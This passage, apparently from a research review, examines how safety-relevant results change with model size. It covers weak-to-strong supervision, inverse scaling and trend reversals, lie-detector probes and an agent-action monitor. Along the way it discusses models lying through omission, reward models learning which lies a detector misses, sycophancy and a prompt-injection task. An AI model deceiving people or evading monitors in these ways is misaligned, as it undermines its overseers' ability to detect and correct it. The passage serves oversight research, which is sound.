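The detection rate applies only to the kinds of lies in the test data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also examined deceptive answers that models had written without being told to deceive. The probe flagged 9% of these at 8B and 2% at 70B. Many misled subtly, through omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did, so the team doesn't take the low rates as strong evidence that the detector is broken. But a 99% detection rate on DolusChat gives little indication of how many spontaneous lies the probe would catch.

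The results also depend on keeping the model close to its reference. A divergence of 0.15 is twice the 0.075 that the makers of Olmo 3 reported for their final training run, but more aggressive training could move a model further from its reference. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, increasingly use weaker penalties on divergence. The 2026 study included no such training. Monitors for reasoning models could read the written reasoning as well as the activations, but long reasoning might make deception harder to detect.

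## Weak-to-strong studies: two model sizes vary at once

Weak-to-strong studies use a small model as the labeller who makes mistakes, whereas the lie-detector experiments simulated one with fixed scores. A larger model learns from the small model's labels, and researchers check whether it becomes better at the task than the small model. This imitates a future in which people have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Trends are harder to interpret in this setup because each result depends on two model sizes, and either can increase.

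### Three training runs and one ratio

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this set-up at the AI company OpenAI. It needs a task with known answers and three training runs:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a separate set of examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. Fine-tune a larger model on the supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
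3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

PGR is 0 if the student performs the same as its supervisor and 1, or 100%, if it matches the ceiling. It is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. It can exceed 100%, as *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports for one pair of GPT-2 models.

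Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling 80. PGR is 10/20, or 0.50. With the same supervisor and a larger student model, the student scores 74 and the ceiling is 90, so PGR is 14/30, or 0.47. The larger student is 4 points more accurate, but PGR is lower because the ceiling is 10 points higher.

PGR is also unreliable when the supervisor and the ceiling have similar scores. If the supervisor scores 70 and the ceiling 72, an error of one point in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. The other two scores contain errors as well. If all three have independent errors with standard error $\sigma$, the standard error of PGR is approximately

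$$\frac{\sigma}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}\sqrt{1 + \text{PGR}^2 + (1-\text{PGR})^2}.$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the strong model's ceiling that the student recovers, and it becomes less precise as that gap shrinks. If the three scores have independent errors of 2 points each and PGR is 0.5, the error in PGR is 0.12 for a 20-point gap and about 1.2 for a 2-point gap, so the second result is too imprecise to be useful. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, excluded four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly.

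### Other ways PGR can mislead

A method's accuracy gain can shrink while its PGR gain grows. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14B Qwen student with each of two supervisors, GPT-2 and the more capable Qwen 1.8B. Their method first teaches the student to predict which questions it can answer correctly. The student then trains on its own answers to those questions. For the rest, it trains on the supervisor's labels, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table compares this method with ordinary training on the supervisor's labels, using differences calculated from the published scores.

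| Test | Accuracy gain, GPT-2 supervisor | Accuracy gain, Qwen 1.8B supervisor | PGR gain, GPT-2 supervisor | PGR gain, Qwen 1.8B supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 5.4 points | 2.5 points | 19 points | 26 points |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 2.8 points | 2.5 points | 11 points | 23 points |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 3.1 points | 2.5 points | 14 points | 23 points |

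On all three tests, the method looks less useful in accuracy but more useful in performance gap recovered (PGR) when the supervisor is better. This is because PGR divides the accuracy gained by the gap between supervisor and ceiling. On SciQ, that gap was 28.7 points with GPT-2 but only 9.6 with Qwen 1.8B, so each point gained added about three times as much to PGR with Qwen.

Some methods improve the ceiling as well as the student. Burns and colleagues gave the student extra practice at predicting the text of chatbot conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. Because the practice also helped models trained on correct labels, they gave it to the ceiling too before calculating PGR. Using the old ceiling would have credited the weak-to-strong method with a general improvement. According to the theoretical analysis in *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), adding training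 data can also improve the student while lowering its PGR.

Even a correctly calculated PGR doesn't measure benefit as the pass conditions define it, because it compares the student with a smaller model. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), the students were chat models that could already follow instructions. A 7B Qwen model averaged 35.2 on two tests of answer quality before any weak-to-strong training. After training on answers from an unaligned 3B model, it averaged 23.4, about the same as the 3B model. Its PGR would be close to zero, which could be read as no effect, even though the training lowered the student's score by about 12 points.

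A weak-to-strong study should therefore report the student's score before training, how much its method improves on ordinary training with the same labels, and all three scores used to compute PGR. PGR helps compare tasks with different ceilings, but it is a poor pass condition by itself.

### Three trends in one grid

Researchers with several model sizes can test every pair in which the student is larger than the supervisor. The grid below uses invented numbers for models that would score 60, 70, 80 and 90 if trained on correct labels. Each cell gives the student's score, followed by its PGR.

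| Supervisor | 4B student | 16B student | 64B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 65 (0.50) | 70 (0.50) | 74 (0.47) |
| 4B | – | 76 (0.60) | 82 (0.60) |
| 16B | – | – | 87 (0.70) |

- **Fixed supervisor, growing student.** Reading along the top row, PGR goes from 0.50 to 0.50 to 0.47.
- **Fixed student, growing supervisor.** Reading down the last column, PGR rises from 0.47 to 0.60 to 0.70.
- **Fixed gap, both growing.** Reading down the diagonal, where the student is always four times as large as its supervisor, PGR rises from 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.70.

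The top row best matches people supervising increasingly capable systems, because human ability stays roughly constant while the models improve. The last column shows what one model gains from better supervision, such as when experts replace novice labellers. The diagonal is closer to a plan in which each generation of AI helps supervise the next. In this example, a researcher could truthfully report that PGR rises with scale along the column or the diagonal, even though it falls slightly along the top row, which matters most for human supervision.

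Counting cells also overstates the evidence in a grid. Four sizes give six pairs, but only the smallest supervisor has three students. The cells aren't independent, since one unlucky ceiling run changes PGR throughout its column. Six sizes give 15 pairs, but only five use the smallest supervisor. If the claim is about a fixed supervisor, 15 runs are better used to train those five students with three seeds each than to fill the grid once.

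### Opposite trends on language and chess

Burns and colleagues used a series of base models with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. The models' training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, far more than in most ladders. The researchers tested them on 22 language datasets, on finding the best move in chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, which meant predicting which of several chatbot answers people preferred.

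With ordinary training on the supervisor's labels (naive training), students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the trends in PGR were much less uniform.

| Task | Typical PGR | As the student grows | As the supervisor grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap is small | Falls | Rises |
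| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low | Stays low |

Under a rule that performance gap recovered (PGR) must not fall as the student grows, naive training would pass on language tasks and fail on chess. If the rule were that the student must beat its supervisor, naive training would pass on nearly every task, including reward modelling, where roughly 90% of the gap remained. Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align chatbots, so its low PGR is the most worrying of these results. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

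They also tried bootstrapping, which replaces one large jump in size with several small ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on. They used two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student.

Bootstrapping improved PGR on chess, especially for the larger students. With naive training, accuracy levelled off as the gap widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. This fits the naive results, since chess was the only task where small gaps gave much better PGR than large ones. On the grid, bootstrapping reaches the end of the top row through several steps like those on the diagonal, so it can help only if those steps work well.

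### The confidence loss helps most at the widest gap

A student trained on a weak supervisor's labels can learn the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data and perfect imitation, it would agree with its supervisor on every question, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, students often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data.

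Their most successful remedy on language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which encourages the student to trust its own judgement. For a yes-or-no question, the student's training target becomes

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{supervisor's label} + \alpha \times \text{student's own guess},$$

where the guess counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $\alpha$ is usually about 0.5. If the supervisor gives yes a probability of 30% and the student leans towards yes, the target rises from 0.30 to $0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$. The target now favours the student's answer. To keep the guesses balanced, EleutherAI's version sets the boundary between yes and no at the median of the student's last 32 predictions.

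The confidence loss did slightly worse than naive training for smaller students, but with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. A rule requiring a benefit at every size would have rejected this method, even though it was the best in the study for language tasks at the widest gap between supervisor and student.

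A plausible reason for the pattern is that reinforcing a student's own guesses helps only if those guesses are usually better than the supervisor's when the two disagree. A student barely more capable than its supervisor may not meet that condition. Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss worked mainly by making students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

Researchers could allow for this by setting a minimum gap before the runs, as they would a minimum capability. For example, they might count only pairs whose ceiling is at least 10 points above the supervisor's score on a separate set of questions. This would also exclude the pairs for which PGR is least reliable. Burns and colleagues kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of method development, which is another way to guard against fitting methods to the results.

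The choice of checkpoint can distort the comparison too. On language tasks with large gaps between supervisor and student, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of the supervisor's labels raised PGR by about 15 percentage points for naive training but only about 5 for the confidence loss. A researcher who stopped both at their best test scores would therefore understate the confidence loss's advantage over naive training by about 10 points. Supervisors of superhuman models wouldn't have the correct labels needed to choose checkpoints this way.

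### Do later studies find the same trends?

Most later studies cover a much smaller part of the grid. Some, such as *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, use one main pair of models. In that study, AI agents searched for better training methods.

EleutherAI also used one pair, with a 0.5B Qwen model supervising an 8B Llama model. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21. If a fair coin toss decided the winner on each dataset, 16 or more wins would happen only 1.3% of the time. But tests that also accounted for the size of each difference gave p-values of 7.9% and 13.5%, which suggests that the confidence loss tended to trail by more where it did worse than it led by where it did better.

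This result neither confirms nor contradicts the large gain at the widest gap. EleutherAI guessed GPT-4's size to estimate where its own two models would fall on the original study's chart, and found that the confidence loss had little effect in that part of the chart. Its researchers warn that their negative results may not apply to larger models.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, covered more of the possible size pairs, using smaller models. They tested six pairs from four sizes of GPT-2 and six from four sizes of Pythia, with three seeds on each of two datasets, one about harmless answers and one about helpful ones. The student's raw accuracy generally rose with the size of either model, but raw accuracy doesn't measure the benefit of weak-to-strong training.

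The proposed method uses reverse KL divergence instead of ordinary KL to measure the difference between student and supervisor during training. Ordinary KL pushes the student to match all of the supervisor's probabilities, including unreliable ones, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on answers about which the supervisor is confident. Among the GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of model pair and dataset, although these results aren't independent because several students learned from the same supervisor. The largest students had only about 1.5B parameters, and models of every size used the same learning rate.

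Yao and colleagues also found that the confidence loss helped modestly when the smallest GPT-2 model supervised the three larger ones. Burns and colleagues had found that it slightly hurt small students, so the size at which it starts to help may depend on the task or the model family.

The experiments of Lang and colleagues make the pattern even less clear. With GPT-2 supervising the 14B model, the confidence loss raised accuracy by 4.3 points on SciQ but lowered it by 3.7 on BoolQ, where PGR fell to −11%. With Qwen 1.8B as the supervisor, the gap on BoolQ was narrower, and the confidence loss raised accuracy there by 1.7 points, with PGR reaching 33%. A minimum gap of 10 points would have admitted both pairs, so the method would still have failed a test that included BoolQ.

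The selective method passed on all three tasks with both supervisors, but part of its benefit may come from extra data. To learn which questions it can answer, the student trains on correct labels from another set of science questions, ARC. In a control run with Qwen 1.8B as the supervisor, the student received this training but used the supervisor's labels for every question in the main task. This produced about 75% of the full method's accuracy gain on SciQ, 67% on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA. The study had only one student, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts with larger students.

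*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* used two main pairs, a 3B Qwen model supervising a 7B one and a 3B Llama model supervising an 8B one. Its method generates answers by comparing the supervisor before and after alignment training and favouring words that the training made more likely. The student learns from these answers, then learns to prefer them to its own. Average scores rose from 35.2 to 52.7 for the Qwen student and from 26.5 to 41.6 for the Llama student. Students trained with the confidence loss scored 25.3 and 16.0, well below their starting scores.

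After further experiments with other pairs, the researchers concluded that the gains are larger when the size gap between supervisor and student is small and when the student is large. They base the first conclusion on a fair comparison between 1.5B and 7B supervisors of the same 7B student. For the second, they compare a 3B model supervising a 7B model with a 1.5B model supervising a 3B model. Both models are larger in the first pair, so this comparison is closer to the fixed-gap trend and doesn't isolate the effect of a larger student. Comparing 3B and 7B students under the same 1.5B supervisor would isolate that effect.

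| Study | Pairs | Larger student, same supervisor | Better supervisor, same student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | A grid spanning seven factors of ten in compute | PGR rises on language, falls on chess and stays low on reward modelling | PGR rises on language and chess |
| EleutherAI | 1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yao and colleagues | 12, in two families | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
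| Lang and colleagues | 2 | Not tested | Accuracy rises on all three tasks, PGR on only one |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | 2 main pairs and several others | Not isolated | Gain over the untrained student rises |

In these studies, better supervisors produce better students. The studies provide much less evidence about what happens when the supervisor stays fixed and the students get larger, which is the trend that matters most for human oversight. Apart from Burns and colleagues, no study in the table reports a trend over more than three students with the same supervisor, and the students in those trends are small.

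Other work suggests that this trend depends on the measure and the training method. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varied both sizes while training language models from scratch. Every smaller teacher made an 8B student worse at predicting text like its training data, but smaller teachers still helped with unfamiliar text and later tasks. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) in which adding labels from the teacher eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the gap between the two models was large. Researchers should therefore use the same number of labels for every pair and, if possible, repeat the comparison with a different number.

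The supervisor needs careful tuning too, because a poorly tuned one could make weak-to-strong training look better than it is. In a simplified mathematical model, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) found that a student's error can often fall faster than its supervisor's as data increases if the supervisor is poorly tuned, but not if the supervisor is optimally tuned. Another theoretical study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), predicts that a sufficiently large student is more likely to beat its supervisor, but that the gain levels off as the student keeps growing.

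### Why the analogy may fail for superhuman models

Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The first is that future models may copy human errors more easily than today's models copy the errors of small models. A model trained on large amounts of human text will probably be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. If people then train it on their own labels, it may learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the best answer it could give.

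Replacing the weak supervisor model with a human could change the trend across sizes as well as the average result. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even though their training rewarded copying. But larger models may be better at predicting human mistakes, in which case larger students could copy more of them.

Researchers disagree about how serious copying already is. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argue that a student trained directly on weak labels will learn the supervisor's mistakes, which limits its accuracy. They show the strong model some of the weak answers as examples, ask it to write new answers, and train it on those. In one test, a 7B model answered a film question in the style of a pirate, as intended, but named the wrong actor. GPT-3.5 picked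 up the style from such examples and named the right actor. Like the confidence loss, this approach relies on the strong model already having the knowledge.

The second reason is that the student's pretraining data probably included people answering similar questions correctly, so the weak labels only had to bring out an ability already demonstrated in that data. A superhuman ability may have no such demonstrations and could be harder to bring out. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise image models that had never seen classification labels during pretraining. It is encouraging that the students still did much better than AlexNet, but recognising everyday objects is not a superhuman skill.

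Their reward-modelling results also measure only how accurately a model judges answers. They didn't train a chatbot to score well with the resulting reward model, though doing so could expose errors that an ordinary accuracy test misses. Lang and colleagues add that the strong and weak models in their experiments differ only in pretrained model size, whereas future systems may also differ in reasoning and planning.

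Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy by having children aged about eight or nine supervise today's strongest models and checking whether the results look similar. That would replace the small models' errors with human ones, on tasks where adults still know the answers. For tasks that no person can judge, researchers won't have the correct labels to train a ceiling model or calculate PGR, so they will have to rely on trends measured on easier tasks and with weaker students.

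## How a trend can reverse beyond the largest model tested

A trend can hold in every model researchers test and still reverse in a larger one. The best-known cases come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks that show inverse scaling, where larger language models do worse than smaller ones.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its results. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions and a plot of how well GPT-3 models of different sizes answered them. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants couldn't pick questions that suited one model family. They also had people answer a sample from each winning task, and these answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won a prize. On most of the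 winning tasks, performance got worse with size in the majority of model families.

These trends would have passed a demanding filter for spurious results, but they were poor predictors of how larger models would perform. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM model had 540B parameters, compared with 280B for the largest model in the contest, and used nearly five times as much training compute as any contest model. Four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six showed U-shaped scaling, where performance fell at first and then rose again as model size increased. On the remaining task, PaLM's performance improved throughout.

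The evidence for the upturns is limited. The team tested only four PaLM sizes (1B, 8B, 62B and 540B), so each upturn depends on one or two models. The 1B model was trained on only 40 billion tokens, whereas the compute figures imply roughly 780 billion for the 540B model. The left-hand side of each curve therefore reflects differences in both model size and amount of training data. On several U-shaped tasks, the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

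The trends also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each question, the four remaining inverse trends became U-shaped or flat. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a similar effect on ordinary benchmarks. Hakim picked the 115 of 1,485 problems on which models of up to 10B parameters beat much larger ones. An instruction to answer briefly took the large models from 13 points behind to 8 points ahead on school maths problems, and from 27 behind to 16 ahead on science questions. On the other three benchmarks, the small models stayed ahead.

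Part of that swing probably comes from selection. Hakim chose problems that the large models had failed with the original prompt. The models gave the same answer every time they saw that prompt, so they failed those problems again, whereas with a new prompt they could answer differently. Comparing the two prompts on all 1,485 problems would avoid this bias.

### Why performance can fall and then rise

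Wei and colleagues suggest that U-shaped tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. Small models can do neither task and guess at random. Medium-sized models learn the distractor and score worse than chance. Large models recognise the real task. The team calls this explanation speculative and didn't test it.

One of the U-shaped tasks, NeQA, shows how this could work. It takes ordinary questions and inserts the word "not", so the distractor is to answer the original question. Suppose each question has two possible answers. Let $q$ be the probability that a model would answer the original question correctly, and $r$ the probability that it takes the "not" into account. If the two are independent, its accuracy is

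$$A = rq + (1-r)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(r-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A small model that can only guess has $q = 0.5$ and scores 50%, whatever $r$ is. A medium model with $q = 0.9$ and $r = 0.1$ scores 18%. A large model with $q = 0.95$ and $r = 0.9$ scores 86%. Both abilities improve steadily with size, but accuracy falls and then rises. PaLM's actual recovery on NeQA was much weaker, and even the best model scored close to chance.

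A researcher who sees only accuracy falling can't tell whether larger models will recover. The formula suggests measuring $r$ separately, for example by asking the model to restate the question. This could warn of a reversal by showing that $r$ is rising towards 0.5, the point at which accuracy climbs back above chance.

Performance can also rise with model size and then fall, as McKenzie and colleagues found in a task called Prompt Injection. The prompt in this task contains an instruction to ignore any later instructions, followed by one. A plausible explanation is that a model has to be fairly capable before it is inclined to follow the later instruction at all. Someone who tested only the smaller models would have concluded that scale makes models better at resisting injected instructions. That mistake would matter for AI agents that read web pages and emails written by strangers.

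### How two smooth curves can cross

The results so far are scores on tasks. A method's benefit is the difference between two scores, so it can change sign even if neither score changes in an unusual way.

Suppose that for a model with $N$ billion parameters, the baseline fails on $40N^{-0.4}$ percent of requests, and the same model with the method fails on $20N^{-0.2}$ percent. Both failure rates fall smoothly as models grow, but the baseline's falls faster. The two rates are equal when $N^{0.2} = 2$, or $N = 32$.

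| Model | Baseline failures | Failures with the method | Benefit in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0 | 50% |
| 4B | 23.0% | 15.2% | 7.8 | 34% |
| 16B | 13.2% | 11.5% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 32B | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 128B | 5.7% | 7.6% | −1.8 | −32% |

A team that tested 1B, 4B and 16B models would find a benefit at every size, although the method does harm above 32B. The benefit shrinks as model size increases, which is a clear warning, and the team would catch the problem if it rejected results in which the benefit declines too fast.

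Predicting where the curves cross is harder. A straight line through the first three benefits, measured in percentage points, reaches zero at about 18B, which is too early because the decline slows down. The logarithm of the ratio between the two failure rates falls in an exactly straight line in this example, so extrapolating it gives the correct answer, 32B. With real data, nobody knows in advance which measure will follow a straight line.

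A second example gives almost no warning. Let $x$ be the number of factors of ten between a model and the smallest one on the ladder, and suppose the benefit in points is

$$B(x) = 5 + 4x - 1.5x^2.$$

If the smallest model has 0.1B parameters, the benefits are as follows.

| Model | 0.1B | 0.3B | 1B | 10B | 100B | 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Benefit in points | 5 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 7 | 3.5 | −3 |

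On a ladder from 0.1B to 1B, the benefit grows at every step, so the method would pass even the strictest condition. Extending a straight line through those three results gives a benefit of about 15 points at 1,000B, where the true value is −3. The growth slows from 1.6 points in the first step to 0.9 in the second, but ordinary noise between runs would hide a difference that small.

### From worst to best at 7B

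A comparison of training algorithms appears to show a large reversal over a fairly small range of model sizes. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used a shared code base, oxRL, to compare eight algorithms on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B parameters, with GSM8K as the main test. The reversal concerns only the five algorithms that were run at 7B.

The simplest of the five methods, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on correct solutions. The other four (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO) learn from judgements about which answers are good or bad. Of these four, only SimPO doesn't compare the model with a frozen copy of itself during training.

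| Gain over the untrained model, in points | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 0.6 |
| SimPO | 6.5 | 7.5 | −3.8 | 10.0 |

SimPO was the worst of the five methods at 0.5B and 1.5B and lowered the score at 3B, but it was the best at 7B. A researcher who screened methods on the three smaller models would have rejected SimPO and kept supervised fine-tuning, which added almost nothing at 7B. Li concludes that rankings at 3B or below don't predict results at 7B and advises people to test at the size they plan to use.

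The advice is sensible, but the evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks, mainly because of how the test marked answers. The scores above count an answer as correct only if it appears in a set format. Li also reports scores under a more lenient rule that accepts the right number in other formats.

| Method | 1.5B, strict format | 7B, strict format | 7B, lenient format |
|---|---|---|---|
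| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under lenient marking, SimPO is fourth of the five at 7B, so its rise from worst to best mostly reflects formatting. Supervised fine-tuning drops from first at 1.5B to last at 7B under either rule. The marking rule matters even more at 3B, where the untrained model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one. The three methods with lenient scores there got between 41% and 44%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore looks helpful at 3B if formatting counts and very harmful if it doesn't.

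The repeat runs at 7B don't measure how much scores vary by chance, because a software bug gave the training data the same order whatever the seed, making the runs identical. Li fixed the bug and repeated the experiments at 1.5B and 3B, where the rankings held, but did not repeat those at 7B. After the fix, two DPO runs at 3B scored 16.5% and 12.4%. A similar spread at 7B could easily change the ranking, since the best and worst methods are less than 5 points apart under lenient marking.

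Tuning is another concern. Every method used the same learning rate at every size. The 7B runs trained small LoRA adapters, while the main runs on smaller models changed all the parameters. Li compared the two approaches at 3B and found differences of less than 2 points, but the effect could be larger at 7B. The test prompt also changed, with no worked examples at 0.5B and eight at 1.5B and 7B.

The study tests mathematics rather than safety, and the differences between methods hardly carried over to other tests. On a harder maths test at 1.5B parameters, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other. The study illustrates how rankings can change with model size, but it doesn't show how often the rankings of safety methods reverse.

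### Where might a shrinking benefit reach zero?

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, provide a safety example with only two sizes. They trained a monitor that checks each action an AI agent proposes and decides whether to let it continue, ask for clarification or stop it. They measured the monitor with Youden's J, which is

$$J = \text{share of unsafe runs flagged} + \text{share of safe runs left alone} - 1.$$

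J multiplied by 100 is 0 for a monitor that guesses and 100 for a perfect one. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published scores.

| | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| J before training | 28.5 | 35.9 |
| J after training | 53.0 | 54.4 |
| Gain in J | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Extra safe runs left alone, in points | 15.9 | 11.2 |
| Extra unsafe runs stopped in time, in points | 5.7 | 1.0 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the monitor's gain persists as the model grows. At 8B the gain remains, but it is 6 points lower than in the smaller model. If it keeps falling by 6 points with each doubling in size, it reaches zero at about 68B. If each doubling instead leaves about 76% of the previous gain, the gain is still about 8 points at 64B and never reaches zero. Both rules fit the two results perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

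Even the straight-line forecast is very imprecise. The team ran only one seed at 8B, and the three seeds at 4B had a standard deviation of 0.8 points in J. If the 8B gain were off by twice that much in either direction, the line would reach zero at 37B or 190B instead of 68B. The team also used the same training settings at both sizes, so the smaller gain at 8B could partly reflect poor tuning.

The separate parts of the score are a more useful warning than the extrapolation. Training barely increased the share of unsafe runs that the 8B monitor stopped in time, because the untrained 8B model already stopped 77% of them. Most of the benefit of training came from fewer false alarms. A developer who cares mainly about preventing harm might therefore be much closer to the point where training stops helping than the gain in J suggests.

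Larger models also start from a higher baseline. With the same prompt and no extra training, four commercial models scored between 55.7 and 66.6, all above the trained 8B monitor. Training might improve those models too, but a rise of only 1.4 points in the trained score between 4B and 8B is not enough to infer that. The training labels came from GPT-5.6 Luna, which itself scored 55.7. If the trained monitors are learning to match Luna's judgement, training a stronger model on the same labels could make it worse.

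The small-agent study *Feedback That Backfires* tested more model sizes but had the same difficulty. It measured how much more likely an agent is to repeat a failed tool call when its record contains that call. The effect tended to be weaker in larger models, and a straight line fitted to the six results reaches zero at 37.6B parameters, about 22 times the size of the largest model tested. Leaving out one model at a time put that point anywhere from 20B to 79B.

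The study reports the 37.6B figure to argue against using it. It had separated the harm caused by copying the failed call's text from the effect of the error message, and found that larger models copied less but didn't make better use of the message. In an 8B or 70B model, copying might keep declining, or the model might start to make better use of the message. These two changes would produce different curves, and results from the small models can't show which will happen.

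### What causes a reversal, and what warning does it give?

Some causes of reversal leave signs in smaller models, while others leave none.

| Cause | How the benefit reverses | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Competing processes | A helpful effect and a harmful one both change with size, and the harmful one overtakes | The benefit grows more slowly or shrinks, or separate measurements show the harmful effect growing |
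| A ceiling | The baseline leaves few failures to fix, but the method's side effects remain | The baseline approaches a perfect score |
| A new capability | A larger model can do something that makes the method unnecessary or defeats it | Often none in the benefit, though separate tests may show the capability emerging |
| A changed training recipe | The next model learns from different data or goes through different post-training | None in the earlier models' results |

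Measuring competing processes separately is the best way to anticipate a reversal. In the lie-detector experiments, for example, the final deception rate alone would not have shown that larger reward models could more easily learn which lies the detector missed.

A ceiling alone can only shrink a benefit to zero. The benefit becomes negative only if the method also does some harm. Suppose a safeguard prevents half of all failures but introduces one new failure in every hundred requests. If the baseline failure rate is $p$ percent, the benefit is $0.5p - 1$ percentage points. That is 9 points when the baseline fails 20% of the time, but it becomes negative once the baseline rate falls below 2%. Researchers can anticipate this reversal if they count new failures separately from prevented ones.

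A reversal caused by a new capability is harder to anticipate. In the 2023 weak-to-strong study, the confidence loss slightly hurt weaker students but helped a lot once students were capable enough. A method that helps smaller models could likewise become harmful at a larger size if, for example, the larger model could tell which of its answers a monitor would miss. Testing for that ability would be more informative than measuring the method's benefit at one more model size, but researchers have to think of the ability before they can test for it.

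A changed recipe can reverse a trend from one model generation to the next. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight Gemini models from three generations on 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most sycophantic. The larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model in the 2.5 generation (averaging 1.94 versus 1.71) but less sycophantic in the 3.0 generation (1.46 versus 1.53). Someone who inferred from the 2.5 models that sycophancy increases with size would have predicted the wrong direction for the 3.0 pair.

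The change isn't clean evidence about size, because Pro and Flash are products that may also differ in training, and the main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the models tested. The 3.0 gap is only 0.07 points, and it reverses for some prompts. When users asked for praise and the models had no special instructions, the two 3.0 Pro versions scored 3.19 and 3.29, compared with 2.64 for Flash. On those prompts, the larger product was more sycophantic in both generations.

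### Why fitting a bend needs data beyond it

Researchers can replace the straight line with a curve that allows for bends. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one bend, it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}.$$

The variable $x$ is the quantity that grows, such as model size, and $y$ is the outcome, such as a failure rate. The constant $a$ is the floor that the outcome approaches if it keeps falling, and $b$ sets the height of the curve. The curve bends at size $d$, and $f$ determines how gradual the bend is. The difference $y - a$ is roughly proportional to $x^{-c_0}$ well below $d$ and to $x^{-(c_0+c_1)}$ well above it. If $c_0 = 0.4$ and $c_1 = -0.6$, the failure rate falls with size before the bend and rises after it.

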